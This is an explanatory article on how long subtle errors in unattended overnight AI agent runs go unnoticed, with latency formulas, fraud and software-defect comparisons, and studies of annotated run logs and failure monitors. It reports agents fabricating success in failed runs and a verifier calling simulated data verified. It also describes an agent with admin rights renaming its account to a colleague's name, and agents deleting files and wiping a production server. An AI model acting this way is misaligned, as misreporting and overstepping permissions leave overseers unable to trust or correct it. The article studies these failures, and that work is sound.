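# How long subtle errors go unnoticed in overnight AI agent runs

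## Overnight agent runs and the meaning of detection latency

In an overnight agent run, an AI agent works unattended for hours, usually on an instruction that a person gave at the end of the working day. The person examines the result the next morning or later. Detection latency is the time from when the agent makes an error to when someone able to act on it learns of it. The delay matters because the agent may build on the error in the meantime, and someone may have to throw that work away.

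Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. At its centre is a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. A model alone can't run anything. Software around it assembles the text that the model receives, calls the tools, keeps track of the state of the work and schedules checks; Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call this software the harness. One turn of the agent, consisting of some reasoning and one action, is a step. A run is everything from the instruction to the stop, and the run log is the full record of its steps, tool calls and results. (Research papers mostly say "trajectory" or "trace" for the log.)

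Much of the evidence on agents comes from programming, where work is stored in a repository that holds the code and its history. Finished work usually reaches its owner as a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the code. The owner can read the changes line by line and then accept or reject them.

### Setting up a run

In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) describes an unattended computer that starts a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on eight repositories five times a day. The agent sorts reported problems, fixes failing automated tests, builds features that Holloran filed the night before, and opens pull requests. Holloran reviews and merges them, and the next session starts from whatever has changed. Engineers at OpenAI were doing something similar in 2025. One pointed Codex, the company's coding agent, at poorly tested code overnight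 and woke up to pull requests with runnable tests.

Before leaving, the person has to decide on the agent's instruction, tools, permissions and stopping rule, and on a summary to read in the morning. The instruction can be minimal. In a case study in *GenericAgent* (2026), the session began when the system detected that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes, and the agent chose its own tasks from built-in maintenance routines. Its permissions were correspondingly narrow. It could inspect, report, build tools and make reversible changes on the local machine, but the policy prohibited publishing, payments and destructive changes to the system.

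Permissions for an overnight run must be set in advance because nobody is there to grant them. By default, Claude Code asks a person to approve each action, so an overnight run would halt at the first request. *KAPPA* (2026), a system that checks the proofs in statistics papers, uses a permission file that allows its own scripts and refuses everything else, including network access and edits to the paper being checked. After each session, a controlling program counts the refusals in the log and stops the work if the file has blocked commands that should have run. The program also ends the run when every result has either a verdict or a note explaining why there is none, or when a session makes no progress. It writes the reason for stopping to a status file and can produce a final report, which the person reads first.

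Agents also stop too soon. The harness in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) keeps an agent running for tens of hours by automatically replying whenever the agent ends its turn: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." After a few hours, the agents became less active and often fell into idle loops, so the harness restarts the session every hour. Five minutes before each restart, it prompts the agent to update its memory files. The next session works from those files and the rest of the workspace, so a wrong note in the memory files can persist after the session that produced it.

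### How long agents work unattended

In ordinary use, Claude Code usually works for surprisingly short stretches. Anthropic measured the length of its turns, each running from when Claude Code starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), published in April 2026, provides an independent check using coding sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. It reports a median of about 20 seconds for Claude Code and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes.

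In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) added up how long Codex was active for each OpenAI employee in a day. The median was 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. The 99th percentile was recently about 71 hours a day, which means roughly three agents working around the clock rather than one three-day run.

None of these figures says much about nights. Anthropic's cover interactive sessions only, and Johnston and colleagues leave out turns that run as part of a batch script, so a scheduled job like Holloran's probably falls outside both. Long unattended runs appear instead in individual accounts, most of them from the autumn of 2026:

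- *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports five runs in which agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before producing a draft research paper. They received no research advice and made no permission requests.
- Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed one night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of a phone app in 14.6 hours.
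- In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), the longest stretch of running time without a human message was about 21 hours. Eight agents logged 259 evaluations in it, of which automatic integrity checks rejected 5.

These cases were selected, so they show what people can do with agents more than how often they do it. Still, given these examples, an overnight run is unremarkable by late 2026.

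The length of a run is easy to confuse with the size of the task or the number of steps. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026, more than 70% of Codex users asked for something that would take a person over an hour, but the agent may need only a few minutes. Most research on agent errors counts steps, which don't convert into hours at any fixed rate. In Blahunka's overnight run, for example, the model was working for only 26% of the time, and much of the rest went on tests and builds.

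People seldom interrupt an agent even when they are present. In Anthropic's data, new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users also let it act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. Baumann and colleagues found interruptions in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but after about 46% of prompts the user let the agent finish and then sent a correction. So most corrections in daytime use come from a person who looks at the result within minutes. In an overnight run, nobody interrupts the agent and corrections wait until morning, by which time it may have built a good deal on top of the mistake. In Blahunka's setup, a managing agent merged each feature before starting the next, after two other AI reviewers had checked it. A mistake in the second feature that got past those reviewers could have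 sat underneath nine more features.

### Loud and silent errors

A loud error produces an explicit signal, such as a failed test or an error message. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a run in which an agent called `sudo`, a program for gaining administrator rights, on a machine that didn't have it. The terminal immediately displayed an error saying the program was not found.

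A silent error leaves every automatic signal normal, so someone has to examine the content to find it. Wang and colleagues describe a run from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the company chat, where a repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which had administrator rights in the chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. The chat software had accepted both the renaming and the message, so nothing triggered an alarm.

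Whether an error is loud depends partly on what checks exist. This one would have been loud if a test had compared the account's name with the staff list. Even a loud error at three in the morning reaches only the agent and the log, unless someone has set up an alert to wake a person.

Engineers who study dependable systems also distinguish between faults, errors and failures, and Wang and colleagues use the same definitions. A fault is a possible cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure occurs when the system does not deliver what it was supposed to. In the chat run, the fault was the decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory. The errors were the wrong name in a shared system and the agent's assumption that Alex had received the question. The failure was that no server started. Zhao and colleagues use "error" for the wrong step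 itself, but the difference hardly matters for timing, since the wrong state begins with the wrong step.

Many errors never cause a failure. In three of the five research runs above, the harness condensed the agent's conversation to save space, and the agent then mistook a message it had already answered for a new one. It extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. All five drafts still arrived within the time limit, and in one of the three runs the agent noticed the mistake and withdrew the extension.

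### Five moments on one timeline

An error that someone eventually corrects has five moments worth dating. Three of them (the error, lock-in and the first sign) come from Zhao and colleagues, who marked them in the logs of failed runs. The table uses an invented example. On Monday at 18:00, a shop owner asks an agent to compile a sales report. The agent stops at 04:00 and says in its summary that the report is complete.

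| Moment | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent takes the wrong step | Monday 22:00: it treats prices that include sales tax as prices without tax |
| Lock-in | The point after which the agent is never seen to recover | Monday 22:20: it starts building every later table on the wrong prices and never returns to them |
| First sign | Something appears from which a person who looked could tell that something is wrong | Tuesday 01:00: it writes a yearly total that disagrees with the shop's ledger |
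| Notice | A person able to act knows of the error | Wednesday 09:00: the owner compares the two totals |
| Repair | Someone has undone the damage | Wednesday 11:00: a corrected report replaces the old one |

Lock-in is a judgement made in hindsight about the agent, and a person could often still rescue the work after it. It can come before or after the first sign of the error. In the example it comes before, so the agent can no longer correct itself when the odd total appears, and a warning then can help only the person. But a test can also fail a minute after the mistake, when a warning can still help the agent, and lock-in then follows only because the agent spends the next hour repairing the wrong thing.

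A loud error first shows up as an error message or a failed test, and a silent one as a piece of content. That content may be there from the start, like the renamed account, which anyone who opened the user list could see. It may also appear only after the run ends, for example in a customer's complaint.

Detection latency runs from error to notice, 35 hours in the example. Lock-in plays no part in it. It divides into three stretches:

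detection latency = (first sign − error) + (first review after the sign − first sign) + (notice − first review after the sign)

Suppose the owner skimmed the sales report on Tuesday at 09:00 and accepted it. In that case, the error produced no sign for 3 hours, went another 8 hours before a review, and remained undetected for 24 more because the review missed it. Each delay has a different remedy. More frequent reviews would not shorten the first, because there was nothing to see until 01:00, but an extra automatic check might have produced a sign sooner. The second depends on when people review and how much they have to review. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even non-technical staff would need half the work week to read everything their agents produce. The third depends on the catch rate, the chance that one review finds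 an error that is present.

*Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026) describes an AI-assisted camera system that photographs fruit flies as they develop. During unrelated work on the system's dashboard, the video service that supplied the pictures stopped. Nothing restarted the capture, and the series lost 51 hours of pictures before anyone noticed. Anyone who opened the series would presumably have seen that new pictures had stopped coming, so nearly all of the 51 hours passed before anyone looked. The builders afterwards added a regular "still operating" message sent from outside the agent. If the message stops arriving, the researcher knows that something has failed.

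An error counts as noticed when someone who can act on it knows about it. If an agent comes across evidence of its own error but leaves it out of the morning summary, the detection latency keeps increasing.

Time to repair is measured from when someone notices the error. It was 2 hours for the sales report, and it can be minutes if the owner only has to decline a pull request. Repair can take a long time even when detection latency is very short, if the agent has already changed something outside its own workspace. In the chat run, for example, restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have undone the account's renaming.

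Detection latency is also separate from the length of the run. The sales run lasted 10 hours, and its error went unnoticed for 35 hours. Comparing the new yearly total with the ledger at 01:05 would have cut the latency to about three hours without shortening the run. An error in a 22-minute run can go unnoticed for weeks if nobody opens the log.

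## Calculating the delay and the damage

When a person reviews an agent's work at regular intervals, three numbers determine how long an error is likely to survive. They are the time between reviews (T), the catch rate (p), and the wait from the error to the first review that could reveal it (w). The expected detection latency, meaning the average over many such errors, is

expected latency = w + T(1 − p)/p

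The delay arises because periodic inspection, unlike constant monitoring, reveals a failure only at the next inspection, as *An Estimation Method Using Periodic Inspection of Indicators* (2016) notes.

The rest of the formula accounts for reviews that miss the error. If each review finds the error with probability p, finding it takes 1/p reviews on average. All but the last are misses, so the average number of misses is 1/p − 1, which equals (1 − p)/p. Each miss adds one interval T to the delay. For the skimmed sales report, w was 11 hours and one miss added another 24.

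### A nightly run as an example

For example, suppose an agent runs every night from 22:00 to 07:00 and makes an error at 23:30. A person reviews the work at 09:00 each morning, so w is 9.5 hours and T is 24 hours. If the catch rate is 0.4, roughly what experiments with people reviewing agents' work have measured, the reviewer misses the error 1.5 times on average. This adds 36 hours, so the expected latency is 45.5 hours. With a catch rate of 0.8, the reviewer misses the error 0.25 times on average, which adds only 6 hours.

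| Routine | Wait w (hours) | Catch rate | Expected latency (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review at 09:00 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 45.5 |
| One review at 07:00 | 7.5 | 0.4 | 43.5 |
| Reviews at 09:00 and 21:00 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 27.5 |
| Two people review separately at 09:00 | 9.5 | 0.64 | 23.0 |
| One better review at 09:00 | 9.5 | 0.8 | 15.5 |

Getting up early saves two hours, and doubling the catch rate saves thirty. In this example, misses add more time than the wait whenever the catch rate is below about 0.72. (If finished outputs sit in a queue before anyone opens them, that time belongs to w as well.)

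The delay also varies widely around the average. At a catch rate of 0.4, the reviewer finds 40% of such errors on the first morning, after 9.5 hours, but about 8% get past the first five reviews and survive for more than 105 hours.

These calculations assume that each review has the same chance of catching an error, even if earlier reviews missed it. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) makes the same assumption about inspectors who search for concealed computer servers. If one visit succeeds with probability d, two visits both fail with probability (1 − d)². But one of the reasons it gives for a failed visit is that the owner has disguised the racks as ordinary servers. The disguise would presumably work just as well the second time, so the two failures may not be independent. Similarly, a wrong number that looks plausible would presumably get past a second review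 as easily as the first.

Suppose that half of all errors are easy, with a catch rate of 0.7, and half are hard, with a catch rate of 0.1. The average catch rate is still 0.4, but the expected latency rises from 45.5 hours to about 123 hours, because a hard error takes ten reviews to find on average. So the 45.5-hour estimate is probably too low, even for someone who faithfully rechecks everything.

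### When nobody looks again

Few people would recheck everything. Someone who accepted Monday's output has little reason to open it again on Tuesday, when a new night's work is waiting. Suppose instead that a missed error comes to light only in use, 14 days (336 hours) after the agent made it. The expected latency is then

0.4 × 9.5 + 0.6 × 336 ≈ 205 hours

Each error goes unnoticed for either 9.5 or 336 hours, and the average is 205 hours. Every ten percentage points added to the catch rate shortens the average by almost 33 hours, so raising the rate to 0.8 brings it down to about 75 hours. Reviewing at 07:00 saves less than one hour.

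The 14 days are invented, and a real figure could be a day or a year. Real routines probably fall between the two models. If Tuesday's run builds on Monday's faulty output, for example, the reviewer may get a second chance to catch the error when something odd turns up in the newer work.

### Three ways damage can grow

Latency matters because of what happens meanwhile, and that depends on the kind of error.

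When damage accumulates at a constant rate, the expected damage is the hourly loss times the expected latency, whatever the shape of the latency distribution. *Imperfect inspection games over time* analyses this case, with an inspector who can overlook a violation and whose loss is proportional to the time until detection. The stopped fruit-fly camera is another example, since each hour of delay meant another hour of missing pictures.

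However, only the hours in which an error can do damage should be counted. A wrong price in an online shop loses money day and night, but a wrong assumption in an agent's code spreads only while the agent is working. In the nightly example, the agent works for 7.5 hours after the error on the first night and for another 9 after each missed review. The average total is 21 working hours at a catch rate of 0.4 and 9.75 at 0.8. Moving the review from 09:00 to 07:00 does not reduce this total, because the agent has already stopped by then.

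**Later work building on the error.** If each affected piece of work feeds into others, the damage can multiply. Let the damage be 1 unit at the first review and grow by a factor g with every further night. The chance that the reviewer misses the error exactly k times and then finds it is p(1 − p)^k, and by then the damage is g^k. The sum over all k is

expected damage = p / (1 − (1 − p)g)

as long as (1 − p)g is less than 1. With damage growing by half each night (g = 1.5), the result is 4 units at a catch rate of 0.4 and about 1.1 units at 0.8. If the damage doubles each night, it is 1.3 units at 0.8, but at 0.4 the sum has no limit: the damage doubles every night while the chance that the error is still there falls by only 40%. A real project is finite, so growth stops once everything in it is wrong. Still, under fast growth the few errors that survive many reviews account for most of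 the expected damage, and the average latency becomes a poor guide.

**One irreversible act** can do all its harm at once. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an incident in which Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of work with it. Neither error was subtle, but a subtle error can be just as immediate and irreversible. If an agent emails one client's figures to another, the harm is done when the message arrives, and every automatic signal may stay normal. Noticing the error at 07:00 instead of 09:00 may allow an earlier apology, but it doesn't undo the disclosure.

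Whether an action can be undone depends on what it changed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which the software can always cut back to an earlier point, from changes to the outside world. Some actions leave the outside world unchanged, some have effects that an exact inverse can undo, and irreversible ones have no acceptable remedy. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) does not count a restored local file as proof that a disclosure has been undone, since whoever received the information still has it.

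### Isolating the output until review

One way to limit irreversible mistakes is to have someone review the agent's actions before they take effect. The agent works on a copy and lists any payment, message or change to a live system as a proposal. *MMLA* (2026) recommends separating proposals from execution in AI systems that update themselves. The system makes proposals in a sandbox (an enclosed environment), and a separately governed program selects which ones to carry out. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that holding external actions in a buffer for validation reduced irreversible mistakes. Holloran's pull requests isolate code in much the same way.

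If the reviewer rejects isolated work, no customer has seen it and no money has moved. The loss is mostly the computing and the time, which *Revisable by Design* treats as sunk costs, plus the reviewer's attention and a day's delay in getting the result. In the nightly example, at most 7.5 hours of agent work depend on the error. The 90 minutes of good work before it may be recoverable, depending on how closely the checkpoints are spaced.

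The alternative is to let the agent act and undo its mistakes afterwards, but few tools exist for this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism, and even fewer offered a way to undo external effects.

However, isolation ends when the reviewer accepts the work, and at a catch rate of 0.4 the reviewer accepts 60% of the errors. Suppose again that missed errors surface after 14 days, and that each error does harm for as long as the output is in use. Isolation then reduces the average time a faulty output is in use only from 205 hours to 196, because errors that pass review account for nearly all of that time. At a catch rate of 0.8, isolation reduces the average from 75 hours to 65. Isolation is therefore very good at stopping a disastrous act that the reviewer will recognise, but it does little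 about slow damage from an error that the reviewer will miss.

Holding all output in the sandbox until 09:00 also delays the correct output, and it doesn't work for an agent that answers customers at night. If the next night's run builds on unreviewed work, wasted effort accumulates from night to night, even though nothing has left the sandbox.

### Fraud: duration and loss

These models assume that a longer delay does more damage. Records of real losses can partly test that assumption, and fraud examiners keep some of the most extensive. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, regularly surveys its members about occupational fraud, in which people cheat the organisation they work for. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases. The table adds a rough monthly rate, which is each median loss divided by the midpoint of its duration bracket.

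| Time until detection | Share of cases | Median loss | Rough loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 | $13,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 | $11,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 | $8,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 | $8,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 | $10,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 | $15,000 |
| Over 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 | – |

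The losses rise almost thirtyfold from top to bottom, but the monthly rate shows no steady trend. At first glance, fraud seems to do damage at a constant rate rather than a growing one. ACFE itself calculates a loss of $9,400 a month. Security Magazine's *Average fraud costs companies more than $1.5 million* (2020) reports a similar figure of $8,300 from the 2020 edition.

The data can't support ACFE's interpretation of the $9,400 as the cost of each additional month of delay, because each row of the table covers a different set of frauds. The frauds that last longest may have been larger from the start.

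The perpetrator's rank may affect both how long a fraud lasts and how much is lost. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months and cost $50,000, or about $6,300 a month. Those by owners and executives lasted 23 months and cost $475,000, or about $20,700 a month. An executive can reach more money and can probably also hide the theft for longer. Longer duration accounts for a factor of only about three in the nine-and-a-half-fold difference in losses, and the faster monthly rate accounts for the rest.

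Frauds of the same duration can also differ greatly in size. Frauds by one person and frauds by three or more both lasted a median of 12 months, but the median loss was $55,000 with one person and $324,000 with three or more. Expense-claim frauds lasted 18 months, longer than most, but cost only $36,000, perhaps because small sums attract little attention. The median loss fell from $145,000 in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) to $104,000 two years later, but the median duration was 12 months both times.

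The sample is biased because ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case they had recently investigated, which leaves out small frauds, and because nobody can report a fraud that is still undetected. Fraud is also deliberate, and in 89% of the cases the perpetrator took steps to conceal it.

For agents, the closest equivalent of rank is probably the breadth of their permissions. An agent with access to many systems can make larger errors that are also harder to trace. So if long-lived agent errors turn out to do more damage, that alone won't prove that earlier detection would have prevented the extra damage.

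### Do late software defects cost more?

Software engineers have a much stronger version of the claim. According to *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023), Barry Boehm and Victor Basili summarised the evidence as showing that fixing a problem after delivery often costs about 100 times as much as fixing it during requirements and design, or about 5 times as much for small, non-critical systems. If anything similar held for agents, a two-week delay could be ruinous.

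*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. All the teams used the Team Software Process, in which developers log their working time in minutes and record the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. The researchers grouped the defects by the phase in which they arose and compared the time per fix across later phases.

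They found hardly any increase. A design defect took a median of 11 minutes when the developer found it in design review and 14 minutes in acceptance testing, the last phase before delivery. For coding defects, the median rose from 10 minutes in code review to 16 in acceptance testing. Only defects from the planning phase showed a statistically significant rise, from 8 minutes in requirements review to 24 in unit testing, when developers test individual pieces of code.

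Delay may still increase the time needed to fix an error. Requirements defects took 13 minutes to fix in the earliest review and 33 in integration testing, where developers combine the pieces. That difference was not statistically significant, but fix times varied so widely that a real doubling could have been hard to detect. The data are much stronger evidence against a hundredfold rise than against a threefold one. The projects were also small, with a median of six people and 61 days, and the records stop at delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that older studies reported steep increases well before delivery, so some sign of the increase should have appeared in these records. They conclude only that the effect isn't universal.

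The evidence on the other side is weaker than its fame suggests. Many articles credit a hundredfold increase to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Computer Things' "I ****ing hate Science" (2021), an essay on software research, reports that Laurent Bossavit looked for the study and found that the institute, if it existed at all, was an internal training programme.

The multipliers have nevertheless reached the debate about AI. Berry's *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software* argues that correcting a requirements defect during programming costs ten times as much as writing the code correctly. At that rate, if a quarter of AI-written code is wrong, fixing it would cost 2.5 times as much as writing everything by hand. Berry takes the factor of ten from the median of nine earlier estimates in a NASA report. Menzies and colleagues had traced those estimates to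 their origins and found that only one rested on data from real projects and four were made-up examples.

Berry's table also contains newer figures that are harder to dismiss. In one row, the cost of fixing a requirements defect rises from 1 to 1.6 in design, 4.9 in coding and 6.7 in testing. *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, the source of these figures, analyzed 588 defects reported over 4.5 years of an automotive project at Bosch. This was only one project, but it was long enough for other work to build on each mistake for years. The difference from the 61-day projects fits the idea that dependent work drives up the cost, but hardly proves it.

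The kind of defect may matter as well as its age. The Computer Things essay cites research by Dewayne Perry in which the defects that took six days or more to fix were problems such as clashes between features and poor system-wide performance. Such problems are hard to fix and tend to surface late, so the type of defect may explain part of the apparent added cost of finding it late, just as rank complicates the fraud figures. The essay still tentatively concludes that late defects cost more.

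*Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026), which is about labelling data, lists three conditions for early checking to be worthwhile: errors can spread between stages, errors found later take more rework to fix, and an early check can find the error. It presents the transfer from software to labelling as a hypothesis, and the transfer to agents should be treated the same way. All three conditions hold for the sales report with the wrong tax treatment, yet the repair took only two hours. It would have taken far longer if the owner had accepted the report and used its figures in a year of tax returns.

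## Annotated run logs: when errors begin and when they show

A reviewer can find an error only after it has left some sign. Run logs are the best evidence of how long that takes. Someone who knows how a run ended can read back through its log and mark the step where the error began and the step where it first showed.

In July 2026, Zhao and colleagues published a large study of this kind on coding agents that type commands into a terminal. The agents attempted 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark whose automatic tests check only the final state of the machine. Seven 2025 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tried each task in three agent frameworks. The researchers dropped runs that crashed or timed out, which may have removed some of the longest. Of the 1,794 runs they kept, 1,184 had failed. The 21 combinations of model and framework passed between 19% and 45%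 of their tasks, so these agents were much weaker than those of December 2026.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each log, and two people then read the whole log and settled every label. They agreed almost perfectly on the time points, with a kappa of at least 0.94. (Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.) Starting from the same draft probably helped. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave their annotators only neutral summaries of what happened in each log, and two people who read the same log picked the same step as the origin of the failure in 40.3% of cases. In 38.1% of cases, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Those logs were several times longer, so the draft can't explain the whole difference in agreement. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) also reports only moderate agreement, a kappa of 0.538, on which steps in long logs are errors.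 Given this disagreement, the exact step numbers below deserve some caution.

### Why the median recovery window is one step

In the failed runs, the median decisive error (the one that settled the outcome) came at step 7, and median lock-in came at about step 12. Among the failed runs that showed a visible sign, the median first sign came at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so a typical failure began roughly a quarter of the way through and became visible past the middle.

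Subtracting 7 from 12 suggests that the agent usually had five steps in which to save the run. Yet Zhao and colleagues report a median recovery window, from error to lock-in, of one step. Both figures are right. A median of differences is not a difference of medians, because the run in the middle of one ranking is usually not the run in the middle of another. Five invented runs show how this can happen:

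| Run | Error at step | Lock-in at step | Recovery window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 25 | 18 |
| D | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| E | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| Median | 7 | 12 | 1 |

Run C pulls the median lock-in up from step 8 to step 12, compared with what it would be if C had also locked in after one step. In the last column, C is just one long window among four short ones. (Averages, unlike medians, do subtract: 13.4 − 9.4 = 4.)

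The real recovery windows are similarly lopsided. In 39.1% of failed runs, the error and lock-in fell on the same step. But 43.9% of failed runs left at least three steps for recovery, and about a fifth (239 runs) left more than ten. An alarm five steps after the error would therefore come too late in most failed runs, but in time in at least a fifth.

### A failed command that stayed hidden

In one run, an agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and `cd` (change directory) into it. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked.

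At step 6, the agent tried to set up a branch, a separate line of work in the repository. It again saw no output and committed itself to building the site in the directory it had never left. Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at this step. The agent then wrote every page in the wrong place without getting an error message. At step 23, it ran `git add -A` to gather the files for saving, and the terminal displayed an error because the directory was not a git repository. This first sign came 17 steps after lock-in and 21 steps after the original error. Printing the name of the current directory at step 3 would presumably have exposed the mistake at once.

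In 57.9% of the failed runs, as in this one, the decisive error was that the agent ignored, forgot or misread information that was already available. The most common specific cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption. A lack of knowledge or ability caused 32.8% of the failures, and obstacles in the environment caused most of the rest.

### What agents do after lock-in

Agents seldom stop on their own once a run can no longer succeed. Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In 24% of failed runs, the agent noticed that something was wrong but spent most of its remaining steps fixing the wrong problem. These runs continued for a median of 21 more steps and accounted for 39% of all the work done after lock-in.

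In 26% of the failed runs, the agent fabricated success, claiming results or completion based on fake evidence. The fabrication began at or after lock-in in 84% of these cases, and the median onset was the lock-in step itself. So fabrication is mostly a response to a failure that has already happened. In the morning review, a summary is therefore least reliable for the runs that need the closest look.

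In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and, before lock-in, in only 37% of the failed ones. Harder tasks may explain part of this gap. Still, printing more warnings to the terminal probably won't help much if agents ignore them.

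### Monitoring unfinished runs

A second model could watch for the signs that the agent overlooks. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run, without the outcome, and asking it to judge whether the run had already locked in. They used 2,659 openings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

When the monitor raised an alarm, it was right 82% of the time (its precision). It flagged only 18.2% of locked-in openings (its recall) when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. The requirements helped most with errors that are visible only by comparison with the instruction. Recall rose from 3% to 22% for ignored requirements and from 15% to 32% for false assumptions, but only from 38% to 42% for obstacles in the environment, which tend to show in the agent's behaviour anyway. This is a reason to give a monitor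 the full instruction when it watches an overnight run.

The monitor gave almost no advance warning. Its median lead time over lock-in was zero, and it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in. The 82% precision also comes from a test in which half the runs had failed, so more of the alarms would be false where failures are rarer. A late alarm still has some value overnight, since it can stop hours of useless work and show the person which log to open first.

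Some other monitors score much better, but often by recognising hard tasks rather than spotting errors. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and published monitors often reach 0.85 to 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show how task difficulty alone can produce such a score. In their example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A rule that rates every attempt at the harder task as risky, without reading any log, has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs, but does no better than guessing within either task.

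When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same task by the same model, monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in the run and higher later. But the team estimates that monitors would need to score about 0.84 to 0.93 for stopping runs early to be worthwhile.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a somewhat better result on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. Halfway through a run, an outside monitor scored 0.680, while the agent's stated confidence scored 0.560. That comparison probably mixes easy and hard questions too. By the end of the run, the agent's confidence scored higher, at 0.933 against 0.806 for the monitor, so it may be worth including in the morning summary for this kind of work.

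Models miss many mistakes even when they read the finished log, which is easier than predicting how a run will end. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models complete logs. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the runs with a mistake, but about two in five of its alarms were false. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%. None of the six found the exact step of the first mistake in more than a third of the software or terminal runs. A small model that the researchers trained on human labels did better than all six, so this skill seems trainable.

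### Evidence that nobody used

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues examined whether the logs of failed runs already contained evidence against the error. They studied 95 failures of multi-agent systems, most of them from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer research questions. The runs were short, with a median of 33 steps in one part of the Who&When sample and 9 in the other.

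A separate instance of Claude annotated each log by filling in a record according to a written protocol. There are no human annotations made with the same protocol to compare against. Claude placed the error's origin within one step of an existing human label in 59% of the 88 runs from Who&When. Where they differed, Claude usually chose an earlier step, often because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that a later step acted on.

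The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the log contradicted the error before the failure. An agent acted on this evidence in 7 of the 68. In 41, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but continued as before. In one of those 19, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

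In 29 runs (31%), an agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the error, and the same loop returned in another form.

Wang and colleagues also had Claude judge which controls could have detected each error and reached the part of the system it affected. More than one control could qualify for the same run.

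| Control | Share of the 95 runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Requirements and limits fixed before the run starts | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |
| A checkpoint | 1% |

The checkpoint comes last because a saved state doesn't detect errors. Claude judged that restoring a checkpoint would have been enough in 35 runs, if someone had known to do it. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

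Nobody reran a failed task with any of these controls in place, so "would have reached" means only that a control could have detected the error and acted on it, not that it would have. Zhao and colleagues tested a monitor that was roughly an independent judge of this kind, and it flagged fewer than three in ten of the runs that had locked in. The figure for human review is especially speculative because no people took part in the runs.

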